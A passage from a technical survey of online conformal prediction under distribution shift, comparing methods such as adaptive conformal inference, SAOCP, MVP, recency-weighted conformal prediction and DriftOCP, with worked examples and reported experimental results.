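The COVID-19 experiment used a regression to forecast the seven-day average of confirmed cases a week ahead in each of up to 3243 American counties. The inputs were cases from the previous three weeks and Facebook survey answers about illness in the community. DtACI ran separately for each county, but the calibration scores came from all counties with data on the previous day. With DtACI and AgACI, coverage over 200-day windows stayed near the 90% target in the four large urban counties shown. With a fixed level, coverage varied widely in some counties and stayed off target in others.

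This experiment gives stronger evidence for coverage than for the usefulness of the prediction sets. The score divides the forecast error by the change in cases since the week before. If the threshold exceeds 1, the set contains every large enough case count and leaves out counts close to last week's. At a 90% level, the threshold stays at or below 1 only if the model beats a forecast of no change in at least nine out of ten counties. Gibbs and Candès don't report set sizes. As written, their formula for a given day's set also uses scores from the day before, which aren't available until six days after the forecast.

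### Combining interval ends and starting new learners

AgACI needs no tuning of the weights. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), a paper about an R package for these methods, describes how AgACI combines the intervals from all candidate step sizes. It takes weighted averages of the lower and upper ends separately, with weights from an algorithm called Bernstein Online Aggregation. These weights depend on the whole history of losses, so AgACI can converge on one step size if the speed of drift is constant, but reacts slowly if that speed changes. The version that Gibbs and Candès tested averages the working error rates instead of the interval ends. Its exact long-run coverage has been observed empirically but not proved.

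In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) handle changes of speed by starting a new learner at every step. They illustrate the need for this with scores that equal 1 in the first half of the data and 100 in the second. At a 90% target, the best fixed threshold for the whole period is 100, so a method that always used 100 would have zero regret, even though its threshold would be 99 units too high throughout the first half. Strongly adaptive regret is instead the largest regret over all stretches of a given length, with each stretch measured against its own best fixed threshold.

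In the SAOCP method, a learner that starts at step t runs for g times the largest power of two that divides t. With g = 8, the learner from step 96 runs for 256 steps and the one from step 97 for only eight. At any time, short-lived learners, which use only recent data, therefore run alongside longer-lived ones, which fluctuate less. SAOCP takes a weighted average of their thresholds, giving more weight to learners that have outperformed the combination.

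With SAOCP, the total excess loss over any stretch of m steps grows at most in proportion to √m, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for all lengths at once, whereas DtACI has to be tuned for one length. The user has to supply an upper limit on the scores.

Each learner uses scale-free gradient descent (SF-OGD), which divides its step size by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. At a 90% target with about 10% misses, the step is roughly η/(0.3√t) after t steps. Run alone from the start, SF-OGD therefore responds to drift more and more slowly. In SAOCP, new learners start with large steps, so the combination can still react.

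### Smaller steps for data that settle down

A shrinking step helps if the distribution eventually stops changing. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, studies quantile tracking with a decreasing step η_t. For independent draws from one distribution, the method's coverage converges to the target at individual time steps as well as on average. In the forecasting example without drift, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.6 points after 10,000 days with η_t = t^(−0.6), whereas it stays at about three points indefinitely with a constant step of 0.1.

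Long-run coverage still converges for arbitrary bounded scores, but the bound is weaker. If no score exceeds B, the share of misses after T steps differs from α by at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T). For errors of at most 10 degrees and η_t = t^(−0.6), the bound is 28 percentage points after 10,000 days, compared with one point for a constant step of 0.1. If the standard deviation keeps rising at the rate in the first table, the excess miss rate is about four points by then and keeps growing as the steps shrink.

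*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* keeps the step constant and adds two corrections to quantile tracking. PID stands for the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard engineering controller. The integral correction depends on the number of misses so far minus αT. It stays small while this excess is small and grows steeply as the excess approaches a chosen limit c. If the correction at that limit pushes the threshold above every possible score, coverage after T steps is at most (c + 1)/T below the target. In the forecasting example, quantile tracking with η = 0.01 accumulates about 150 excess misses in 10,000 days, lowering average coverage by 1.5 percentage points. A limit of c = 50 would reduce that to about half a point.

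The other correction is a separate model that forecasts the next score from earlier ones. It could learn that errors are larger on Mondays or have been growing steadily, and widen the intervals before any misses occur. If the scores have no predictable pattern, its forecasts only add noise.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, compared constant and decaying steps over 10,000 time steps. They trained a random forest once on 500 examples and then tracked the threshold with constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and with steps that decayed like t^(−0.5) and t^(−0.6). They measured the sum over time of the absolute difference between actual coverage and 90%, so errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel. The four settings were:

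- a noise level that jumped from 0.5 to 2 and later to 3.5
- an average outcome that rose by 0.002 at every step
- noise whose standard deviation grew smoothly from 1 to 9
- no change at all

No step size was best in every setting. Large constant steps adapted quickly but gave unstable thresholds when the data were stationary, while small or decaying steps lagged, most clearly after the jumps in noise. Liang and colleagues show these results as graphs, but for the rising average, the size of the lag can be calculated from the update rule. The threshold also has to rise by 0.002 per step, which requires a miss rate of about 12% with η = 0.1 and about 30% with η = 0.01. With steps of t^(−0.6), the miss rate approaches 60% by the end. Liang and colleagues' own method, which restarts its calibration when it detects drift, did about as well in each setting as the best step size for that setting.

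Decaying steps therefore suit a process that is stable or that settles after an initial disturbance, such as the readings from a newly installed sensor. For drift that continues at a steady speed, a constant step or AgACI is enough, and AgACI removes the need to choose the step. DtACI and SAOCP are better suited to drift that speeds up and slows down, though they fluctuate a little more in calm periods. A PID controller helps most when the changes follow a pattern that a model can forecast.

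### Revising past forecast errors

All these methods adjust the threshold or the level but leave the old calibration scores unchanged. This can cause a delay that no step size fully removes. Suppose the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes abruptly and we refit the model every day. The model makes large errors at first and smaller ones as it learns the new relationship. But the large errors remain among the calibration scores and keep the intervals wide long after the model has improved.

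In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute all the calibration scores whenever a new outcome arrives. For each of the last roughly 250 observations, they calculate how large the error would be if the current model had learned only from the others in the window. These leave-one-out errors replace the old scores, and any of the online methods can then set the level.

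Some regression methods avoid refitting the model for every observation, which would be slow. Jun and Ohn use kernel ridge regression, whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes. If Sᵢᵢ is the weight of observation i in its own fitted value, its leave-one-out error is the ordinary error divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ. With an efficient way of adding and removing observations, the computation per step grows with the square of the window length instead of its fourth power. In their timings with a window of 250, an update took 1.4 milliseconds instead of 2.9 seconds.

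They compared this with the usual forward approach, which keeps each error as first computed. The forward approach used kernel ridge regression and three models designed for changing data streams, two based on trees and one on adaptive rules. In the first simulation, the coefficients of a linear model with ten inputs changed abruptly at step 251 of 1000. With kernel ridge regression in both cases, a 90% target and 50 repetitions, the results were:

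| Method for the level | Forward: coverage, width | Retrospective: coverage, width | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step, γ = 0.005 | 95.5%, 4.13 | 90.5%, 2.89 | 30% |
| AgACI | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.5%, 2.94 | 29% |
| DtACI | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.4%, 2.92 | 30% |
| SAOCP | 94.5%, 3.87 | 91.3%, 3.04 | 22% |
| SF-OGD | 94.6%, 3.76 | 90.2%, 2.72 | 28% |

Revising the scores affected interval width more here than the choice of method for setting the level. The five forward widths differ by at most 11%, while the revision narrows each by at least 22%. But the forward intervals cover more than the target, which accounts for part of the narrowing. For normal errors with a constant spread, lowering coverage from 95.5% to 90.5% would by itself shorten the intervals by about 17%.

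The second simulation, with a nonlinear relationship that also changed at step 251, allows a fairer comparison. The forward approach with adaptive rules and SAOCP had 90.5% coverage and a width of 2.66, while the retrospective method with SAOCP had 90.9% coverage and a width of 2.27, which is 15% narrower. The two methods use different forecasting models, so the revision may not account for the whole difference.

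Jun and Ohn also tested the methods on electricity prices, the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, and crime data from American communities, which they ordered to create a shift. In their graphs, the retrospective method's coverage was nearly constant, while the forward methods lost coverage after changes and recovered gradually.

The long-run coverage guarantee still holds after the revision because it applies to any scores. How quickly coverage converges still depends on the method used to set the level. With a constant step, the bound on coverage error shrinks like 1/T. With SF-OGD, it shrinks only like log T/T^(1/4), and at a 90% target the SF-OGD bound exceeds 100% for more than a trillion steps.

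The shortcut also limits the choice of model, since a neural network or a random forest generally has no such formula. The user must also fix the length of the window in advance. A window that is too long keeps observations from before the change in the model and makes the intervals too wide, while one that is too short leaves too few scores for reliable coverage. The best window length, like the best step size, depends on how fast the data change.

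## What long-run coverage does not guarantee

A forecaster can achieve 90% long-run coverage without ever looking at the weather. For nine days she predicts that tomorrow's maximum temperature could be anything, on the tenth she returns the empty set, and then she repeats the cycle. Full sets always contain the outcome and empty sets never do, so her coverage is exactly 90% over every ten days. After T days, her share of misses differs from 10% by less than 1/T, a much tighter bound than the 181/T of adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005. Yet none of her sets is useful, and Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this strategy "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*.

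Liang and colleagues analyse a random version, which returns the empty set with probability α and every outcome otherwise. They define regret as the sum over time of the absolute gap between 1 − α and training-conditional coverage, which is the probability of coverage given the past, including the method's own random draws. If regret per step is small, long-run coverage must be close to the target (their Fact 2.1), because the absolute value of the average gap is at most the average of the absolute gaps. The converse is false, since the random method has long-run coverage of exactly 1 − α in expectation, but its regret over T steps is at least αT for α up to ½.

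This is easy to check. The gap is 1 − α when the set is empty and α when it is full, so the average gap per step is

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α).

At a 90% target this is 0.18, so the regret over 1000 steps is 180. The stated bound is only 100 because it uses the smaller of the two gaps at every step.

An online method can end up close to this strategy by accident. Bastani and colleagues gave adaptive conformal inference 5283 scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5. Any threshold taken from past scores was therefore too low, and only the full set could contain the outcome. With the scores treated as absolute errors and the full set given a threshold of 1, the average interval width was 1.839. Using the full set nine times in ten and a threshold just below the current score otherwise would give 1.85. Setting each threshold equal to the current score would give 0.5.

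The cause here is the use of old scores rather than the coverage guarantee. Quantile tracking with a step of 0.01 would, by its update rule, cover about 89% of the same sequence with an average width of about 0.51.

### Seasons, groups and set size

A user may want small sets and correct coverage over the whole run, in each short period and for each group of inputs. These goals are largely independent. The forecaster's cycle has correct coverage over the whole run and over any ten days. The random version also has correct expected coverage in every group, because its draws don't depend on the input. Both versions fail only on the goal of small sets.

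Other methods produce sets of reasonable size but have the wrong coverage for part of the year. Suppose forecast errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 in summer and 0.4 in winter, with each season lasting half the year. An interval with half-width 1.92 contains 80% of summer outcomes and nearly all winter outcomes, so it covers 90% over the year. Covering 90% in each season requires half-widths of 2.47 in summer and 0.66 in winter. The fixed interval misses twice as often as it should in summer, is almost three times too wide in winter, and is 23% wider on average than the seasonal intervals.

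The coverage proof for adaptive conformal inference doesn't rule out this pattern. With γ = 0.005 and seasons of 180 days, a summer with 80% coverage has 36 misses instead of 18, which lowers the working error rate by 0.09. A winter without misses raises it back by 0.09, so the cycle could repeat every year without violating the coverage bound. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* credits Bastani and colleagues with this criticism and, in response, checks coverage separately at different working error rates.

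Bastani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with groups on 20 years of AMD share prices. They numbered the trading days and formed 20 overlapping groups, one for the days divisible by each number from 1 to 20. They then added noise to each day's return once for every group the day belonged to, so day 12 received six portions of noise and day 23 only one. Adaptive conformal inference had close to 90% coverage over all days but fell short in most of the other groups, by up to about 20 percentage points. Days with only one portion of noise can offset these shortfalls in the overall coverage, because they make up about 17% of all days.

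### Multivalid coverage

Bastani and colleagues rule out such cancellation by requiring a stronger property, multivalid coverage. The user names the groups, which may overlap, and divides the possible thresholds into ranges. For every group and every range, coverage must approach 1 − α over the time steps when the input belonged to the group and the threshold fell in the range. The permitted error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of such steps. It could hardly shrink faster, because even perfect 90% sets have an observed coverage that varies by about three percentage points over 100 steps.

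The empty-or-everything strategy fails this test because its coverage is 0% when the threshold is at its lowest value and 100% when it is at its highest. The two-season interval uses only one threshold and has the right coverage over the year, so it passes unless the user names summer and winter as groups.

Their algorithm, MVP, assumes scores between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. For each group and threshold range, record the number of sets so far and the surplus, which is the number of hits minus 1 − α times the number of sets.
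2. When an input arrives, combine the surpluses of its groups into one imbalance for each threshold range. The imbalance is positive if the range has covered too often and negative if it has covered too seldom, and an exponential formula gives large surpluses extra weight.
3. If every imbalance is positive, use the threshold 0. If every imbalance is negative, use the threshold 1.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring ranges whose imbalances have opposite signs. Choose at random between a threshold just below their border and one exactly on it, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other range's imbalance.

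Suppose the imbalance is −1 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.5 and +3 for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6. The algorithm uses a threshold just under 0.5 with probability ¾ and 0.5 with probability ¼. These thresholds are so close that almost every outcome lies in both prediction sets or in neither. A hit improves the lower range, with weight ¾ × 1, and worsens the upper range, with weight ¼ × 3, so the effects cancel on average. A miss reverses both effects, so they still cancel. The balance therefore doesn't get worse on average, to a first approximation, whichever outcome an opponent chooses.

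The proof requires that scores never have a high probability of falling in any one very short interval. If every score were exactly 0.5, any single threshold would cover either all of them or none. The user can meet this condition by adding a little random noise to the scores. The proven bound is loose. With 20 groups and 40 threshold ranges, it guarantees an error below ten percentage points only after hundreds of millions of steps in the same group and range. Bastani and colleagues believe that their proof, not the algorithm, makes the bound scale poorly with the number of groups and ranges.

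In their experiments, MVP did much better than the bound. It had close to 90% coverage in all 20 groups of trading days, and its sets had an average width of 0.526 on the rising scores. On stable data, the extra requirement made the sets only slightly larger. On 30,000 ImageNet images, the MVP sets contained 2.14 labels on average and had 90.2% coverage, compared with 2.05 labels and 90.5% for an established conformal method. But MVP gives old and recent outcomes the same weight, so it didn't adapt to the changing jumps in Gibbs and Candès's simulation. Its coverage can be wrong for months at a time even if it is correct for each threshold range over the whole run.

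Users who need only group coverage have a simpler option. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, extend quantile tracking by keeping one number for each group. An input's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to. After each outcome, each of those numbers moves by the amount that quantile tracking would move its threshold.

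For groups that don't overlap, such as the two seasons, this is the same as running a separate tracker for each, and the half-widths would move towards 2.47 and 0.66. For overlapping groups, the proven bound is again weak. With 20 groups, scores between 0 and 1 and 10,000 steps, it allows an error of about 12 percentage points in a group that contains half of the steps, and it is too loose to be useful for a group that contains a twentieth. In the experiments of Ramalingam and colleagues, this method reached its target coverage faster than MVP.

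Even multivalid coverage doesn't ensure informative sets. Suppose a faulty program gives every pair of input and outcome a random score between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.9 then gives 90% coverage in every group, but each set is a random nine tenths of the possible outcomes.

### Coverage and pinball loss

Online learning theory usually judges a method by its regret, which here is its total pinball loss minus that of the best fixed threshold. Low regret and correct coverage do not imply each other, even though the 1 − α quantile minimises the average pinball loss.

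Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain the difference in terms of slopes. A sequence of thresholds is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the losses, each taken at that step's threshold, tends to zero. The pinball loss has slope α − err_t, so its average slope is α minus the share of misses, and gradient equilibrium is the same as correct long-run coverage. The slope depends only on whether the set missed, but the loss also depends on how far the threshold was from the score.

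This view also extends the coverage result for quantile tracking to scores with no fixed upper limit. With a constant step, gradient descent reaches equilibrium if and only if its thresholds grow more slowly than time. If forecast errors after t days can be as large as √t degrees, a step of 0.1 degrees keeps the coverage error within about ten percentage points after 10,000 days and one point after a million.

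Ramalingam and colleagues show that a method can have low regret and zero coverage. Their target is 50%, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 below the score, so every set misses and the loss is 0.05 at each step. The best fixed threshold has an average loss of 0.125, so regret is negative. (The paper gives these losses as 0.1 and 0.25 because it omits the factor ½.)

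The same construction works at a 90% target if the misses are small enough. If forecast errors alternate between 1 and 3 degrees and the half-widths alternate between 0.95 and 2.95 degrees, the loss is 0.045 at each step. The best fixed half-width, 3 degrees, has an average loss of 0.1.

A method can also have low regret and still cover too often. In an example similar to one by Angelopoulos and colleagues, every score is exactly 2 and the thresholds approach 2 from above. The average loss tends to its minimum of zero, but every set contains the outcome, regardless of the target coverage.

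Conversely, thresholds can have correct coverage but high regret if they jump back and forth across the best value. The forecaster's cycle is an extreme case. Suppose her errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and treat the full set as a half-width of 10 degrees and the empty set as a half-width of 0. Her average pinball loss is 0.90, compared with 0.13 for a fixed half-width of 1.645, and the difference persists however long she continues.

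Even a method with zero regret and correct long-run coverage can undercover for a whole season. In the two-season example, the half-width of 1.92 is the 90% quantile of the whole year's errors, so no fixed half-width has a lower average loss. Using it all year meets both criteria but gives only 80% coverage every summer.

Low regret does imply correct coverage if the scores are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the threshold doesn't depend on the input, because the threshold is then independent of the score it is compared with. If the threshold depends on the input, low regret no longer guarantees correct coverage, even without drift. Ramalingam and colleagues consider two equally common kinds of input, one with score 0.5 and the other with score 1. Thresholds of 0.4 for the first and 0.9 for the second again give negative regret and no coverage. This matters for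 group methods, which have to use the input to determine which groups it belongs to.

Swap regret is a stricter benchmark that is tied to coverage. It compares the method with a version of itself in which each threshold value is replaced by the best alternative for the steps where it occurred. In the alternating example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 reduces the loss to zero, so the swap regret is 0.05 per step. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each threshold value if the scores are spread out smoothly enough. Low swap regret within every group is likewise equivalent to multivalid coverage, so existing algorithms for swap regret can produce multivalid sets.

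### An opponent who sees the sets

The coverage proof for adaptive conformal inference holds even if an opponent sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. If the opponent picks an outcome outside the set whenever there is one, every set smaller than the full outcome space misses. Any method with 90% long-run coverage must then return the full space 90% of the time, regardless of its score or step size.

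A less extreme opponent can leave the sets small and choose when they miss. Suppose there is frost every tenth night, and a fruit grower's prediction sets miss on exactly those nights. Each miss is followed by nine hits, so coverage stays at 90% indefinitely, but the sets never contain the temperature on a night when the grower needs to protect his crop. A model that is bad at predicting frost can cause the same failure without an opponent.

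The opponent can also allow a run of hits first, which lets him cause a longer run of misses later. With γ = 0.005, 200 hits raise the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.2. He can then cause 45 misses in a row before the sets become full, compared with 23 when starting from 0.1.

MVP protects against some of this, but only against a weaker opponent. This opponent may know the whole past and the score function, but must choose the distribution of the outcome before the algorithm makes its random draw. An opponent who saw the draw could place the score between the two candidate thresholds every time, so that the lower one always missed, the upper one always covered, and the two effects no longer canceled. The grower must also be able to specify frost nights as a group in advance, which he can't do if nothing in the inputs distinguishes them from other nights.

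### Why the guarantee is still useful

Long-run coverage requires no model of the data and no smoothness condition. It holds even when the user refits the model every day, and anyone can check it by counting misses.

Updating the level also changes how a method fails. If the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubles, a fixed 90% interval misses 41% of outcomes, and the user can only discover this by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. If the user updates the level, repeated misses make the sets larger. Larger sets are less useful, but the user can see their size before acting on them.

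The extreme examples rely on ignoring the data or on outcomes arranged to defeat the method. Bastani and colleagues found that adaptive conformal inference came slightly closer to 90% coverage than MVP on the AMD data in its original order and without added noise, although its thresholds fluctuated more. The score in that test divided the forecast error by the expected volatility, so the update had little to correct. With a score like this, long-run coverage is a useful check.

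The other properties need separate checks. Average set size immediately reveals the forecaster's cycle, and counting misses by season reveals the problem with the fixed interval. Such counts are more informative when there are more cases. Over a summer of 180 days, the observed coverage of correct 90% sets has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points if misses are independent, so a true coverage of 80% would usually be obvious. Over 20 frost nights, the standard deviation is 6.7 points, and the grower might need several winters to distinguish 80% coverage from 90%.

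## Coverage at each moment under gradual drift

Long-run coverage holds for any data, but the prediction sets can still undercover for a whole summer. Guaranteeing coverage on a particular day requires an assumption that links that day to the past. A common assumption is that observations are independent but their distribution drifts over time. Past scores are then useful only as evidence about the current distribution, and this evidence gradually goes out of date.

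### Giving recent data more weight

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses the same kind of weighted quantile as the method for covariate shift, but the user fixes the weights in advance, without needing to know how the distribution has changed. Each past case gets a weight between 0 and 1, for example ρ raised to the power of the case's age, with ρ slightly below 1, and the test case gets weight 1.

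For independent scores, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2(p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total weight that case i holds and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of its score and that of the test score.

Suppose there are 19 calibration days and the coverage target is 90%. Scores from the last nine days have the same distribution as tomorrow's score. The distribution for the ten days before them is at a distance of 0.2 from that one. With equal weights, the older days have half of the total weight, so the drift can lower coverage by at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and the guarantee is 70%. If each older day gets a weight of 0.1, their combined share falls to 1/11 and the guarantee rises to 86.4%. With a weight of zero, the drift doesn't lower the guarantee, but the threshold is then the largest of only nine scores.

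The proof of the bound swaps the test case with a randomly drawn case, where case i has probability pᵢ. A position in the sequence is extreme if its score exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. Whatever the scores are, the extreme positions hold at most a share α of the weight. If the prediction set misses, the test score is high enough to be extreme in any position it is swapped into. This step requires that no past case weigh more than the test case. If swaps left the distribution of the sequence unchanged, a miss would therefore have probability at most α. Swapping in case i changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between the original and swapped sequences, which for independent scores is at most 2dᵢ.

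When the data are exchangeable, swapping data points does not change their joint distribution, so the weights do not reduce coverage. The bound also holds for equal weights, which helps explain why ordinary conformal prediction often loses little coverage under mild drift.

Suppose again that the standard deviation of the forecast errors rises steadily from 1 to 2 over 10,000 days. On the last day, a 90% target gives approximately these results:

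| Weights | Average age of the data | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage lost to drift | Random variation in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5000 days | 61% | 11 points | 0.4 points |
| ρ = 0.999 | 1000 days | 85% | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| ρ = 0.99 | 100 days | 89.5% | 0.2 points | 2.1 points |

The actual losses are about a third of what the bound allows. Part of the slack comes from the factor of 2, and the rest from changes that don't move scores across the threshold.

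If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss in coverage is guaranteed to be at most ρᵏ, however different the earlier data were. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and falls below 5 points only after about 300.

The paper tested the weights with full conformal prediction, linear regression and ρ = 0.99. In simulations with 2000 time steps and 200 repetitions, the regression coefficients stayed fixed, changed abruptly twice or moved steadily. A further test used 3444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Average coverage and interval width at a 90% target were:

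| Data | Equal weights | Recency weights for the threshold | Recency weights for the threshold and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Steady drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting only the threshold restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals, because the model still learned equally from old and new data. Weighting the regression as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones wherever the data had changed. A model that treats old and recent cases differently breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction requires, so the method swaps the time label of the test case with that of a randomly drawn past case before training. Equal weights gave 89.9% coverage when the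 electricity records were shuffled, so the original shortfall came from the order of the data.

### How far back to look

The bound for recency weights averages over calibration sets, so it does not account for the risk of relying on very few scores. If all past weights are zero, the bound on coverage loss is zero, but every interval is infinite. Choosing a sensible amount of data requires looking at training-conditional coverage, which varies more when the threshold depends on fewer scores.

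Suppose the threshold is the 90% quantile of the last w scores, with one score per day. Sampling error in its coverage shrinks like 1/√w. The error from drift grows in proportion to wΔ, where Δ is the daily change in the score distribution, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest difference between two distribution functions at any threshold). This distance is the natural measure here because it directly bounds how much the coverage of a fixed threshold can change. It never exceeds the total variation distance.

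Setting 1/√w equal to wΔ gives

w = Δ^(−2/3), with an error of order Δ^(1/3).

If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is therefore a quarter as long and the error doubles.

In the forecasting example, the daily distances add up to about 0.34 over the 10,000 days, so Δ averages 0.000034. Ignoring constants, the formula gives a window of about 1000 days and an error of about 0.03. With the actual constants for normal errors, the best window near the end of the period is about 850 days, and the typical coverage error is 1.3 points. Quantile tracking with its best step size has the same error. A short window and a large step both discount old data quickly, and neither has a clear advantage under steady drift.

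### Choosing the window from the data

The best window depends on the drift, which the user does not know. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) estimates from the scores how far back the data are still usable. It assumes that the calibration scores are independent and have continuous distributions, and that the model was trained on separate data.

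For a window with n scores, they prove that the coverage of its threshold differs from 1 − α by at most the sum of two terms, with probability at least 1 − δ. One is the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the current score distribution and any other in the window. The other is an allowance for sampling error,

(5/4)√(2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ)/n) + 4 ln(2/δ)/n.

For n = 1000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this allowance is 4.1 points. The drift term is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it:

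1. For each candidate window, take the 1 − α quantile of its scores as a candidate threshold.
2. Check this threshold on every shorter window that ends today. If nothing has changed, about 1 − α of the scores in each of them lie below it.
3. Subtract an allowance for sampling error from each discrepancy. The largest remainder, multiplied by 5/12, is the estimated drift.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and sampling allowance.

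The chosen window performs as well as the best window, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. After an abrupt change, it performs like a window that starts at the change. Under steady drift, it achieves the error Δ^(1/3), and choosing it doesn't require knowing Δ.

However, the constants are too cautious for direct use. Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubled 100 days ago and the user has 1000 daily scores. The 90% threshold computed from all 1000 scores is about 1.81, which covers only about 63.5% of the last 100 outcomes. With δ = 0.1, the allowance for sampling error is 25.6 points, which offsets nearly all of the 26.5-point discrepancy, so the algorithm would still choose the 1000-day window over the 100-day one. Han and colleagues reduced the constants in their experiments and, to save computation, considered only windows whose lengths are powers of two.

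They tested the method on simulated data with 1000 periods and on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 826 weeks. The simulated tasks were to estimate a mean and to fit a linear regression, each with fixed and with strongly changing parameters. The following table shows the average absolute gap between actual coverage and 90%, in percentage points, for models trained on the latest period:

| Data | Adaptive window | Best fixed window | All past data | Latest period only |
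|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, fixed | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 15.3 |
| Mean, changing | 3.28 | 2.81 | 7.24 | 15.3 |
| Regression, fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 15.4 |
| Regression, changing | 3.60 | 3.29 | 8.69 | 15.5 |
| Dubai housing | 3.44 | 3.00 | 4.46 | 6.26 |

The best fixed window was the whole history when nothing changed, 64 periods for the changing mean, and 16 for the changing regression and the housing data. The adaptive method performed nearly as well each time without being given the best window. For housing, a 16-week window had smaller coverage errors than the adaptive method with all four models that Han and colleagues trained, and its intervals were never wider on average, so someone who already knows a good window gains nothing from the adaptive method.

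Part of the housing error is also noise in the test. An average week has about 150 test sales, so even perfect prediction sets would show an average gap of about two points.

Han and colleagues also report that recency weights did little better than using all past data, but these results are hard to interpret and so are weak evidence against recency weighting. With ρ = 0.99 per period, the weighted data have an average age of about 100 periods, so the errors should resemble those of a medium-length window. But in the simulations with changing parameters, they match those of the full history to the second decimal place.

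### Restarting when misses become unusual

Choosing a new window at every step requires t candidate thresholds at step t and about t² checks. Liang and colleagues need at most one new threshold and t checks. Their method, DriftOCP, keeps its threshold until either enough new data have arrived or the misses suggest a change. It assumes that the score functions come from separate data, and works as follows:

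1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, … steps, so that round r has 3^r steps.
2. Keep the threshold fixed within a round. It is the 1 − α quantile of the scores from the round before.
3. After each outcome, consider every stretch that ends now and starts within the current round. For each stretch, take the number of hits minus 1 − α times its length, and divide the absolute value by the square root of the length.
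4. If any result exceeds a limit σ, declare a drift and restart with a round of three steps, which still uses the old threshold.
5. If the round ends without an alarm, compute a new threshold from its scores and begin the next round.

The scan has to include many starting points because errors can cancel. If coverage is too high in spring and too low in summer, the total since January may look normal while the total since June does not. The square root makes stretches of different lengths comparable because random variation in the number of hits grows with the square root of the length.

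The experiments used σ = 4 and allowed no alarm in the first ten steps of a round. At a 90% target, an alarm requires 20 misses in a row, or about 150 days at 59% coverage, the level that results when the standard deviation doubles. Within those 150 days, quantile tracking with a step of 0.1 degrees would have made most of the necessary correction. A summer of 180 days with 80% coverage gives a value of about 1.3, which is too low to trigger an alarm. When intervals have become too wide, an alarm requires more than 1600 hits in a row, so they usually stay too wide until the round ends.

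A restart can also reduce coverage. After the first three steps, the threshold for the next nine is the largest of three scores, which covers a new independent score only 75% of the time on average.

The theory uses a much higher limit, σ = 24√(ln(4τ)), where τ is the step at which the round began. With this limit and a 90% target, no alarm can occur in the first 17,000 steps, even if every set misses. The experiments therefore test the algorithm's design, but not the version the theorem covers.

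### Regret and the best possible rate

Liang and colleagues judge DriftOCP by its expected training-conditional regret, the sum of absolute coverage gaps defined earlier. Up to logarithmic factors, this regret over T steps is at most of order

- √((N + 1)T), if the score distribution changes abruptly N times and is otherwise constant
- √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), if the distribution drifts smoothly and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances from one step to the next add up to K

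The method does not need to know N, K or T.

The bound for abrupt changes follows from the scan. Without an alarm, the total coverage error over any stretch of m steps is at most of order √m, up to logarithmic factors. While the distribution stays the same within a round, the coverage error is the same at every step, so the errors don't cancel and the regret of that stretch is also of order √m. The N + 1 stable periods have total length T, so the square roots of their lengths sum to at most √((N + 1)T). Restarts add little, because an alarm is very unlikely when the last two rounds both lie in the same stable period.

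The bound for smooth drift agrees with the window calculation. The average drift per step is K/T, so the error per step is of order (K/T)^(1/3), and T such errors add up to K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the forecasting example this is about 320, plus 100 for √T, again ignoring constants. The strategy of returning either the empty set or every outcome has a regret of 1800 over the same period.

To show that no threshold method can achieve a better rate, Liang and colleagues construct data that are difficult for every such method. They divide time into m blocks and toss a coin for each to decide whether its scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 or rate 1 + ε. The correct thresholds for the two distributions differ by an amount proportional to ε, so any threshold is wrong by order ε for at least one of them. Telling the distributions apart takes about 1/ε² observations. If the blocks are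 shorter than that, a method can't reliably identify a block's distribution before the block ends, and its regret is of order Tε.

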